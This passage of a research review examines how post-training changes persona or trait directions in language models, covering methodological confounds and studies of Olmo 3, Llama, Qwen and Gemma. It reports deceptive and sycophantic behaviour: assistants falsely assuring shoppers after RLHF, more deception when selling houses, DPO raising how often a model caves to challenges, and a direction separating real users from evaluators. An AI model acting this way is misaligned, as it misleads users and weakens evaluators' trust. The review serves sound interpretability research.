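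| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of an inner life | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers rise by 41 points from the first column to the last, with 24 points due to the change of weights and 17 to the template. More worryingly, the second row shows that a comparison can get even the sign of an effect wrong if it changes the format along with the model. Claims of an inner life nearly disappear between the base model in plain text and the post-trained model in its template, but post-training almost triples them when the format is held fixed.

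Maczan also averaged the models' middle-layer activations in each condition. Without the template, the post-trained models' activations were on average only 38% of the way from the base models' activations to the post-trained models' activations with the template. This is weaker evidence than the rates, because the averages also reflect the different texts that the models wrote.

Researchers who extract trait directions from base models avoid the template by describing a character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, wrote prompts about a man called Alex. For the "evil" trait, they also tried two other formats on the same Olmo 3 base model. In the dialogue format, the model read sample conversations and then wrote Alex's next line in a new one. In the narration format, it read a few sample stories and then continued a neutral scenario as a story. Each pair of vectors from the three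 formats had a cosine below 0.5, so changing the format turned the direction of a single trait by more than 60 degrees. The result was similar for Apertus, which has a different developer and different training data.

The choice of judge mattered much less than the format. When a second judge model filtered the answers, each format's vector had a cosine of 0.93–0.99 with the one from the original judge. Vectors from different formats, one from each judge, had cosines of 0.43–0.48.

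All three vectors still steered the model toward evil in all three formats. The narration vector raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100 and the dialogue vector by 18.8, but scores varied so much between answers that this difference means little. The vectors probably share a common core and differ in the kind of evil they add. The description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

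The kind of evil a prompt format brings out affects which other traits the evil direction resembles. A format that brings out cruelty will move the direction closer to rudeness, and one that brings out scheming will move it closer to deception. If the base model gets a character description and the post-trained model gets a system prompt, the difference in format could make post-training appear to either increase or decrease separation.

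Giving both models the same plain text controls for differences in input, but it could miss an axis that appears only inside the chat template, where the assistant persona may be strongest. The post-trained model therefore also has to be run with its template, to show how much the format contributes.

A transcript with ordinary words as speaker labels is a useful compromise. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 models, describes adding chat data to short training runs. When the data contained special tokens, the models wrote those tokens into their answers, and their score on a set of school math problems fell from 49% to zero. When the same template was written in ordinary text, the score was 46%. The experiment concerned training rather than prompting, but it suggests that unfamiliar tokens cause more trouble than the chat layout does.

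### Answers that fail the filter

The format also affects how many answers pass the filter for coherence and trait expression. In the experiment on evil, 72% of answer pairs passed with descriptions, 28% with narration and 14% with dialogue. A vector from the dialogue format therefore represents the minority of cases in which the base model sounded evil.

The answers that the judge keeps aren't a random sample. Imagine that a base model playing an evil character misleads people subtly in most of its answers and threatens them in a few. The judge passes the threats but rejects many of the subtler answers, so the "evil" direction mostly represents threats, and is close to toxicity and far from deception. Suppose the post-trained model writes the same kinds of answers but makes the malice clearer, so that the subtle ones pass too. Its evil direction will be closer to deception and further from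 toxicity. Post-training would appear to have rearranged the traits, when it had only changed which answers passed the judge.

A low pass rate also leaves fewer answers, and the added noise makes directions look further apart. Noise probably isn't the main reason the formats disagree, though. Few dialogue answers passed, yet the dialogue vector's cosines with the other two vectors weren't clearly lower than the cosine between those two. In the comparison across judges, dialogue had cosines of 0.47 with description and 0.43 with narration, while description and narration had a cosine of 0.48.

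To control for the filter, a researcher can select the same number of answers from each model, on the same questions and with a similar spread of trait scores. Repeating the extraction with a lower threshold would show whether the overt answers caused the result. If a model's answers pass the filter on only a few questions, dropping the trait is better than comparing a direction built from three scenarios with one built from twenty.

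### Whose text the model reads

A persona vector is an average of activations over an answer, and each model usually generates its own answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, the model under study answers every prompt twice, once as an aligned assistant and once as a malicious one. Comparing a base model with its successor this way changes both the text and the network that processes it.

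In *VSPO* (2026), a small model writes the answers and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites them toward opposite ends of the property being studied. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses no answers and instead takes the activations at the last token of the prompt. This removes differences in writing, but the resulting direction may reflect the instruction to be dishonest more than dishonesty itself.

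The best way to separate the two changes is a design with four cells. Both models write a set of answers, and both models read both sets. The researcher extracts the trait directions in each cell and takes the cosine between, say, deception and toxicity. The numbers here are invented:

| | Text by the base model | Text by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained model reads | 0.35 | 0.55 |

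The usual comparison uses only the top left and bottom right cells, between which the cosine rises by 0.25. Changing the reader while keeping the text fixed (down a column) raises the cosine by 0.05 for one set of texts and 0.10 for the other, or 0.075 on average. Changing the text while keeping the reader fixed (across a row) raises it by 0.15 or 0.20, or 0.175 on average. So 70% of the apparent merger comes from the change in text. The liars and bullies in the post-trained model's texts are more alike, which raises the cosine even when the base model is the reader.

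The merging hypothesis is about internal representations, so the difference down the columns tests it. The difference across the rows also reflects post-training, but through its effect on what the model writes. The prompt before the text must be identical in all four cells, or format will again be a confound.

This design has a complication of its own, because a model's activations differ between its own text and someone else's. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines the average gap at a given layer as

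$$g = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\bar h(x, y_{\text{ref}}) - \bar h(x, y_{\text{own}})\,\right],$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference answer to prompt $x$ and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's own answer. The paper uses this gap as a steering vector during fine-tuning. For trait directions, the gap is harmless if one writer supplies both the answers with the trait and the answers to subtract, and if it is about equally large for both. It then cancels.

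$g$ doesn't cancel if another model writes the bad answers while the model under study writes the ordinary ones. Every trait direction then includes $g$. Two perpendicular trait directions of length 1 would have a cosine of 0.5 if $g$ were also of length 1 and perpendicular to both. Researchers may be tempted to use another model because many post-trained models refuse to write malicious text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that leading models routinely refused to write the sample stories for their narration prompts, so the team drafted the stories with a version of Llama 3 that had its refusals removed. They used these stories only as examples in the prompt, and the model under study still wrote the answers.

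Using one fixed set of texts for both models takes less work than filling all four cells, and Lu and colleagues did this with text from post-trained models. But texts written by the post-trained model fill only the right-hand column. Reading a lie is also different from telling one, so an auditor who wants to catch a model lying to its users needs the bottom right cell, where the post-trained model produces its own text, even though that cell alone can't show what post-training did to the representations.

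### What gets subtracted

The choice of reference condition can create a shared axis from nothing. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean activations for two bad traits and $\mu_0$ the mean for the reference. Suppose that the three are unrelated, so that they scatter independently around a common center with the same variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The trait directions are

$$a = \mu_A - \mu_0, \qquad b = \mu_B - \mu_0.$$

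Only $\mu_0$ appears in both, so the expected value of $a \cdot b$ is $d s^2$. Each direction contains two independent terms, so its expected squared length is $2ds^2$. In thousands of dimensions the actual values stay close to these, and

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{d s^2}{2 d s^2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Sampling errors in a shared reference can also produce a cosine of 0.5, but those errors shrink as the researcher collects more answers. Here the three true means differ, so more data won't remove the effect. The effect also doesn't depend on the traits being bad. If a researcher subtracts the default assistant's mean from the means for a pirate, a poet and a murderer, all unrelated to one another, each pair of directions will have a cosine of about 0.5.

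If the reference has a different variance $s_0^2$, the formula becomes

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{s_0^2}{s^2 + s_0^2}.$$

Suppose the assistant is an ordinary character in the base model, about as far from the center as any other, and post-training moves it to twice that distance. The cosine between any two bad traits then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though only the assistant has moved.

The assistant now sits at one end of an axis, with the villains and the poet at the other, so the axis separates the assistant from everyone else. This only partly fits the prediction of an assistant-versus-villain axis. The bad traits have merged only if they move closer to one another than harmless characters do under the same subtraction.

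One control is to subtract the average over many characters, using the same characters for both models. With $N$ unrelated characters, the average has variance $s^2/N$ and the built-in cosine falls to $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.02 for fifty characters. The choice of characters still matters, because using only heroes, for example, would bring the problem back.

Another control is to subtract each trait's own opposite, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do. If the opposites are unrelated, the built-in cosine is zero. In their prompts, however, the opposites all describe a virtuous man. The evil Alex's counterpart has "a strong ethical compass", the sycophant's is intellectually honest, and the rude Alex's takes "extraordinary care" with people's feelings. If the positions of two opposites have a correlation of $\rho$, the built-in cosine is $\rho/2$, or 0.3 for a correlation of 0.6.

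The angle between the rudeness and sycophancy directions also depends partly on how the researchers described politeness. The polite character subtracted to get the rudeness direction is warm and attentive, much like a sycophant, so the subtraction puts something like sycophancy into that direction with a minus sign. Researchers can check for this by computing all the directions with two quite different references and trusting only the changes that appear with both.

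### Changes in what the models do

Post-training also changes how often a model deceives, flatters or refuses, so the sets of answers differ even when the prompts are the same.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this with a simulated shopping assistant. The shopper wants a product with a certain feature, and only the assistant can see the product details. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF:

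| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The claims had become much less dependent on the facts. To test whether the model still represented those facts, Liang and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form and measured the probability it gave each option. They conclude that the model still largely represented the truth but reported it less reliably. They didn't examine activations, so this isn't evidence about the angles between trait directions.

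It also doesn't show what RLHF does in general. *RLHS* (2025) describes how these models were trained. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and judged each conversation before learning whether the purchase had worked out, which encourages false reassurance. In another version of the training, the simulated shopper learned the outcome before judging. Human participants regretted 64% of their decisions after dealing with a model from the first version, compared with 23% for the second.

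The direction of the change also depends on the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained Llama-3.1 models in four kinds of conversation. Its score, scaled from 0 to 1, measures how far the conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth.

| Task | 8B base | 8B post-trained | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
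|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Giving nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the house-showing results as increases of 32% and 235%, and the largest reductions as 70% for nutrition and 24% for charity. These percentages need some caution because the score can be negative before scaling. The text also gives 0.52 instead of 0.67 for the 70B model in one place, and the researchers write that post-trained models often became more deceptive at bargaining, which these figures don't support. Still, the contrast between selling a house and giving nutrition advice is large in both models. Deception directions taken from sales conversations and from health advice would therefore come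 from samples that post-training had changed in opposite ways.

Such changes can imitate a change in geometry through the ordinary answers that researchers subtract. Let flattery and toxicity be perpendicular directions $f$ and $t$, each of length 1, and let the model's ordinary answers contain a fraction $q$ of full flattery. The toxicity direction is then $t - qf$ and the flattery direction is $(1-q)f$, so their cosine is

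$$-\frac{q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}.$$

If post-training raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the cosine falls from −0.10 to −0.45. We would expect this result from selective change in a model rewarded for agreeing with people, even though $f$ and $t$ are still perpendicular.

Refusals have the opposite effect, making trait directions look more similar. Moskvoretskii and colleagues can exclude outright refusals because their judge labels them, but a post-trained model may also comply and add a warning. If the answers for every bad trait carry the same kind of warning, all the directions share it. Two perpendicular traits would have a cosine of 0.2 if the warning were half as large as each trait.

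How often a model shows two behaviors is a poor guide to the angle between their directions. In the models that Maczan tested, the chat template made disclaimers more common and claims of an inner life rarer. In the three models where Maczan measured the cosine between the two directions, it was positive (0.17–0.44), although the opposite changes in rate would suggest a negative one.

Using the same texts for both models removes most of these problems. If each model writes its own texts, the researcher should score every set of answers, including the ordinary ones, for every trait in the study and for refusals and warnings. The usual procedure scores each set only for the trait it is supposed to show, so it would miss flattery in the answers used to compute the toxicity direction.

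### Which checkpoints count as base and post-trained

"Base model" often means the model before whatever training a study adds. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, it means the model before the harmful fine-tuning. All four main models had already gone through assistant training by then, so their directions can't show what pretraining produced.

It is similarly unclear whether the shopping experiment started from base models. Liang and colleagues call them base models, and *RLHS* names them only as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. But in a sample answer from before RLHF, the model opens with "I'm happy to help you with that!", reports the product details accurately and offers to look for other options. The model seems to have already learned to be an assistant. If so, the jump from 20.9% to 84.5% is the effect of one extra round of training, and the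 total effect of post-training is unknown.

Even a real base model may have seen assistant data. Many developers now end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* reports that its base models were midtrained on 100 billion tokens. Instruction data from an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, made up 1.1% of them, and Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, made up 5.0%. Another 8.3% were worked-out reasoning traces, many of them written by other language models. The developers included these data deliberately, to prepare the model for post-training. The midtraining data for the predecessor, OLMo 2, also included 17 billion tokens of Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

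The Olmo developers publish their training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, which nobody can rule out. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such output. Assistant data in pretraining makes a base model more like its post-trained version, so comparing the two underestimates the effect of assistant training and favors the conclusion that the post-trained model inherited its properties from the base model.

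A checkpoint from before midtraining would be a better starting point, and Olmo 3 has public ones. It would still be an imperfect control, because midtraining also adds a lot of math and code. The Olmo developers ran a closer comparison while choosing their data. They trained one version with instruction data and reasoning traces and another without, on the same total number of tokens, and compared their benchmark scores. Extracting trait directions from a pair like that would show how much assistant data moves those directions before post-training begins.

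The label on the post-trained model can be just as vague. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 ended its training with RLVR, but *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an Instruct model from the same developers trained with two rounds of SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. Abdulhai and colleagues treat instruction tuning and RLHF as one intervention and discuss their Llama results as effects of RLHF, although Meta's recipe for Llama 3.1 included no online reinforcement learning.

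The choice of algorithm matters even when the preference data are the same. In the shopping experiments, *RLHS* started from Llama-2-7B and compared DPO with PPO, which trains against a separate reward model. Customer outcomes scored −0.51 after DPO and −0.71 after PPO, on a scale where −1 means the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 means no purchase.

Treating post-training as one step can also hide changes, because opposite effects of SFT and RLVR could cancel out and make the separation look inherited from the base model. Measuring after every stage would reveal these changes, but this is only possible for models whose developers release the intermediate checkpoints.

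### A specification for a matched comparison

A fair test of the three hypotheses would need these controls as well as the checks for noise, layer and global shifts.

| Confound | Likely bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Either direction | Same plain text for both models, plus a second run of the post-trained model in its chat template |
| Filtering of answers | Noise looks like separation; overt answers can distort a trait in either direction | Same number of answers, same questions and similar trait scores |
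| Different texts | Changes in writing look like changes in representation | Both models read both models' texts, with one writer for both sides of each subtraction |
| Shared reference | A distant assistant looks like merging | Average over the same large set of characters, with harmless characters as a check |
| Changed behavior | Flattery in ordinary answers looks like separation; warnings in bad answers look like merging | Score every set of answers for every trait and for refusals |
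| Assistant data in the base model | Real changes look like inheritance | A checkpoint from before any deliberate instruction data |
| Several stages treated as one | Opposite changes cancel | Separate measurements after SFT, DPO and RLVR |

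## Trait directions from pretraining through each post-training stage

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, at 17 points in pretraining and again after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The directions form very early and still have some effect in the finished assistant. This is limited support for inheritance, because the experiments follow each trait separately and inheritance is a claim about the angles between traits.

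### How early the directions form

At the first checkpoint, after 4.2 billion tokens, Olmo's writing was too incoherent for the method to work. By 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.22% of pretraining, the method found directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. It didn't find a humor direction until 21 billion tokens, and that direction stayed weak throughout pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested each direction by steering the checkpoint it came from. They scaled the steering vector to half the typical length of the activations at the steered layer (three tenths for humor) and had the model continue twenty neutral scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, Alex has to advise someone on getting ahead quickly in their career. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the judge's average trait score, out of 100. At 12.6 billion tokens, it was 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy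 and 16.9 for impoliteness.

Effects were near zero for random directions of the same length and for directions computed after randomly swapping which answers counted as showing the trait. The real directions had effects three to ten times as large, so the early ones are more than noise. They may form even earlier, but the method can't find a direction in a model that can't yet write.

The early directions still change a lot during pretraining, though. A cosine of 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining means an angle of more than 70 degrees, and most of that gap closes early on. The evil answers also became more sadistic over pretraining, and the sycophantic ones became less evasive about views that deserved a challenge. In Apertus-8B, the model used for replication, sadism also grew but evasiveness didn't decline. "Evil" at 12.6 billion tokens is therefore a slightly different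 trait from the one at six trillion.

### Which traits were close before post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest to measuring separation when they plot all the vectors in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between vectors as well as two dimensions allow. The four traits are separate from the start. Evil and impoliteness then move along parallel paths, which the researchers take as a hint that the two are intertwined, while sycophancy stays near its starting point. Apertus shows cleaner separation and less drift, perhaps because its first public checkpoint comes later, at 1.4% of pretraining.

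Parallel paths don't tell us the cosine. Suppose two trait vectors start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and pretraining adds (1, 1) to both, which takes them to (2, 1) and (1, 2). They are exactly as far apart as before, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8. If the vectors all have length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

Moskvoretskii and colleagues use Euclidean distance but don't say whether they scaled the vectors first, so the parallel paths could mean that the angle between the vectors stayed constant or that it shrank. Some of the shared movement may also come from the prompts, which contrast the evil Alex and the rude Alex with similarly virtuous men.

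Still, the map makes it likely that some hostile traits are already grouped before post-training, so finding evil and rudeness close together in an assistant would be weak evidence that post-training merged them. Sycophancy is more informative because it lies away from the hostile traits in the base model and would have to move to merge with them.

### Whether base directions survive post-training

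Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the post-trained models with directions from the base model. The table compares the effect of the final base model's direction with the effect of each model's own direction, in points out of 100.

| Trait | Source of direction | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Model itself | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Base model | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
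| Sycophantic | Model itself | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | Model itself | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impolite | Base model | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | Model itself | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humorous | Base model | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

All four trait directions from the base model still have a statistically significant effect on the post-trained assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", which fits the persona selection model.

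At the same layer and strength, the base direction for evil has 58% of the effect of the assistant's own direction, compared with 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humor. Either the directions have changed, or the base directions contain material specific to stories about Alex that has little effect in a chat. A change of prompt format alone can turn a direction by more than 60 degrees, so the shortfall isn't necessarily due to post-training.

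Directions from early pretraining raise the finished assistant's trait scores much less. The evil direction from 12.6 billion tokens adds 0.09 points, which is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but too small for a reader to notice. No evil direction from the first 100 billion tokens adds more than 3.4 points, and the impolite directions have no significant effect until about three trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Sycophancy is the exception, since its first direction adds 4.7 points and its last adds 7.1. This fits its position on the map, which barely changes.

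In Apertus, steering with the directions from the final base checkpoint raises the assistant's sycophancy and impoliteness scores by almost 30 points each, but its evil score by only 4.5. The steering strength for evil also drops from 0.6 to 0.3 of the activation length partway through the checkpoints, so the trend over pretraining is hard to interpret.

Even perfect survival wouldn't establish that the angles between traits stayed the same. Let the base directions for evil and sycophancy be $e$ and $f$, perpendicular and of length 1, and let post-training add the same new component $s$ to both, also of length 1 and perpendicular to them. Then

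$$\cos(e,\,e+s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71, \qquad \cos(e+s,\,f+s) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The old evil direction $e$ still has a substantial component along the new one, so it would pass the steering test. Meanwhile, the cosine between the two trait directions has risen from 0 to 0.5, as the merging hypothesis predicts.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report no cosines between different traits after SFT, DPO or RLVR. One matrix compares all four traits' vectors, but they use it to check the choice of judge and discuss only its values for the same trait under two judges. The cosines would have been easy to compute, since they already had the vectors and four traits give only six pairs per model. They also don't report side effects, such as how rude the assistant becomes when they push it toward evil. They released their code but withheld the harmful vectors, so anyone else would have to repeat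 the extraction.

### One direction in seven pairs of models

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared base and instruct models from three families, using a direction for the rhetorical habit of explaining things by analogy. Xu wrote one set of prompts asking for a technical explanation of each of 600 topics and another set asking for an analogy. The direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last prompt token.

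Xu gives two cosines between the base direction and the instruct direction. The maximum cosine is the highest value across all pairings of a base model layer with an instruct model layer. The same-layer cosine compares the two directions at the layer where steering worked best in the instruct model.

| Family | Maximum | Same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.94–0.97 | 0.17–0.46 |
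| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.37–0.66 | 0.31–0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Xu relies on the maximum. Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, but according to Xu, Gemma's developers kept it out. Xu concludes that steering a Qwen assistant "reinforces an intact pathway" from the base model, whereas instruction tuning built the pathway in Gemma.

The same-layer figures don't show this contrast, and if anything they reverse it. They are also the more natural comparison, because an instruct model starts as a copy of its base model, so a preserved direction should be found at the same layer. In Qwen-2.5-32B, some layer in the instruct model has a direction almost identical to one in the base model (maximum cosine 0.97), but the directions at the best steering layer are largely different (cosine 0.17). Xu doesn't say where the maximum falls. If it falls in the first few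 layers, it may reflect little more than nearly identical word embeddings, though those should raise Gemma's maximum too.

Xu's behavioral evidence is also ambiguous, because a model could score low either because it lacks the pathway or because it ignores the question, as Xu partly concedes. A judge rates steered answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and instruction-following, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. The best scores are 1.36–1.88 for Gemma's base models and 3.52–3.90 for its instruct models, compared with 2.57–3.05 and 3.14–3.23 for Qwen's. But Gemma's base models get about 1.2 for instruction-following in every condition, so even a perfect 5 for both analogy and fluency would give them a score of only 2.4.

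Xu also measured how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, which doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The shift was at most 0.018 in Gemma's base models and 0.086–0.100 in its instruct models. This is better evidence that Gemma's base models are inert. However, the shift was only 0.004 in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which Xu interprets as a sign that the pathway was already complete. If a small shift can mean either a missing pathway or a complete one, we can't use it to determine which of the two a model family has. Llama doesn't fit the proposed gradient either, because its maximum cosine is the lowest of all but its base model responds to steering better than Gemma's do.

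The study can't measure separation because it examines only one direction. It does show how much a claim that the direction is preserved can depend on which layers are chosen.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports the stage-by-stage cosines that are missing for Olmo's traits, but for a different sort of direction. This direction comes from sixteen pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the post-trained directions in Olmo-3-7B and 0.83 in the 32B model (angles of 44 and 34 degrees). The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model all had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another.

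If behavioral traits follow the same pattern, SFT is the stage where the angles between their directions could change. That is a big assumption, because this direction represents information in the prompt rather than the model's behavior. Steering effects kept growing from stage to stage even though the direction hardly moved after SFT, so a change in a direction's steering effect is not evidence that the direction has turned.

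### What each stage suppresses

Using directions extracted from each model itself, Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that SFT suppresses only impoliteness, while DPO suppresses evil and sycophancy. On that measure, evil rises from 16.5 points in the base model to 32.3 after SFT, then falls to 17.2 after DPO. They suspect that the rise occurs only because the direction is easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. If so, part of the fall may also come from the extraction rather than from suppression of the trait.

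Impoliteness falls from 38.1 to 2.5 at SFT, which is too large a drop to be ordinary variation. But the base model's impolite direction still raises rudeness in the SFT model by 20 points, so the SFT model can still be made rude. Perhaps SFT made the model so polite that it wrote few clearly rude answers from which to extract a direction. The two tests also used different layers and strengths, which may explain some of the gap.

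The sycophancy figures are very noisy. During pretraining, the steering effect rose from 7 points to 42 between two neighboring checkpoints, and it fell from 36 to 16 in the last stretch before post-training. Both changes are larger than the 15-point drop at DPO. For Apertus, two tables appear to report the same test of the final base model's sycophancy direction, with the same layer and strength, but one gives 11.6 points and the other 26.3.

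The base directions allow a cleaner comparison, since the same vector goes into both the SFT model and the DPO model at the same strength. Fifteen base checkpoints yielded directions for all three bad traits:

| Trait | Directions with a weaker effect after DPO than after SFT | Directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 15 | 0 |
| Impolite | 15 | 0 |
| Sycophantic | 2 | 13 |

The fifteen results aren't independent, because they all involve the same two models, and many of the differences are small. Even so, the pattern contradicts half of the stage account. DPO made Olmo harder to push toward both hostile traits, including impoliteness, but not toward sycophancy, which is the same grouping as on the map from pretraining. Selective change also starts from this kind of difference between traits, although the difference here is in how strongly the directions work, not in the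 angles between them.

Other tests of Olmo 3 seem to contradict the account more directly, because DPO made the model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7B checkpoints harmful requests from two benchmarks. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% and 35.4% of the time, and the SFT model 3.0% and 4.8%. The rates rose after DPO, and the final assistant's were 3.9% and 9.8%.

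The values that Olmo expresses show the same reversal. One test ranks 265 values at every stage, using about 44,000 queries that each implicitly set two values against each other. Protective values, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose in the ranking during SFT, whose data include explicit safety examples. They fell back during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. The ranking changed little during RLVR.

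The preference data are a likely cause. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on these data resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than the SFT model. This also casts doubt on Moskvoretskii and colleagues' explanation that evil falls because DPO adds preference signals against harmful content.

The two sets of results for evil can both be right because they measure different things. The steering test measures how malicious the model becomes when someone steers it toward evil while it answers innocent questions. The safety benchmarks measure whether it helps with harmful requests. The values test also depends heavily on refusal, since refusals best express many of the protective values. A model that explains lock-picking to a burglar because it is eager to help is unsafe but not malicious. DPO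 may have made Olmo more eager to help, which would reduce refusals and make malice harder to induce.

The disagreement about sycophancy is harder to explain away. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo-3-7B a thousand factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in eleven ways. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. DPO raised this rate to 32%, and RLVR left it about the same.

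A steering effect can fall even as the behavior becomes more common, because it is measured as a gain over the unsteered model. If steering raises one model's sycophancy score from 10 to 50 and another's from 30 to 50, the second model has half the gain but was more sycophantic before steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tabulate only the gains. Their sycophancy trait is also broader than caving in to a challenge, since it includes flattery. Still, both the behavior and the results for most of the base directions indicate that DPO didn't suppress sycophancy in Olmo 3.

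Blank and colleagues traced much of the increase to the models that generated the preference data. In 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model caves in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Although the pairs contain no visible examples of caving in, training on answers from these two models produced a model that caved in 35% of the time. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a larger pool of models, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate, so the increase isn't inherent to DPO.

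The two models trained with opposite labels would make a good test of selective change, though Blank and colleagues measured only their behavior. Both start from the same SFT checkpoint and train on the same texts, but one gives in far more often than that checkpoint and the other far less. If rewarding agreement changes the angle between the sycophancy direction and the hostile trait directions, that angle should move in opposite directions in the two models. Swapping the labels also rewards the weaker model's generally poorer answers, so the test would need unrelated concepts as controls.

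## Moral judgement, emotional valence and refusal before and after post-training

Deception, toxicity and other bad traits could share a component before any assistant training if the base model already represents good and bad in general. Studies of moral concepts and emotions are relevant to this possibility, though they didn't measure the bad traits themselves. Refusal matters because it comes largely from post-training, and the direction computed for a harmful trait can partly represent refusal as well.

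### Moral concepts in base models

Moral foundations theory holds that human moral judgment draws on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe for each of these six foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small base model. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences matched for topic, length and syntax, with one sentence about the foundation and the other neutral. The probe's weights served as the direction for that foundation.

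The six directions had an average cosine of 0.232–0.274 in layers 6 to 15, where they were most stable under resampling. Their first axis accounted for 37.9% of the variance, compared with 17.9% for random directions. The average cosine and the variance share are the same finding, because the formula for the share on one axis gives 38% for six directions with an average cosine of 0.26.

As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Their average cosine was 0.013. The share on the first axis was also close to its minimum of one sixth, at 18.3%. This share does not depend on the cosines' signs, so the low average is not the result of large positive and negative cosines canceling out. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because to shrink a cosine of 0.26 to 0.013 it would have to make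 the control directions about twenty times less reliable than the moral ones.

The choice of comparison sentences can also create a shared axis. In another control, Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, and the average cosine rose to 0.53. That is twice the figure for the moral foundations and close to the 0.5 that a shared reference produces between unrelated traits. The extraction method also affects the cosine. At the first layer, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.22 when extracted with probes and 0.41 when extracted from differences of averages, the method used for persona vectors.

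The shared component forms early in pretraining. The average cosine between the foundations rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell to 0.29 by 36,000. It ranged from 0.193 to 0.244 across the layers of the 7B version of OLMo-2, and from 0.219 to 0.287 in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. All three are base models from the same developer, so these figures show that the shared component can form without assistant training, but not how that training affects it.

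It is less clear whether the component separates good from bad. The probes distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong, so they may share only a signal that a sentence has moral content. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, so the probes may be detecting emotion instead. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones.

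### Moral concepts after post-training

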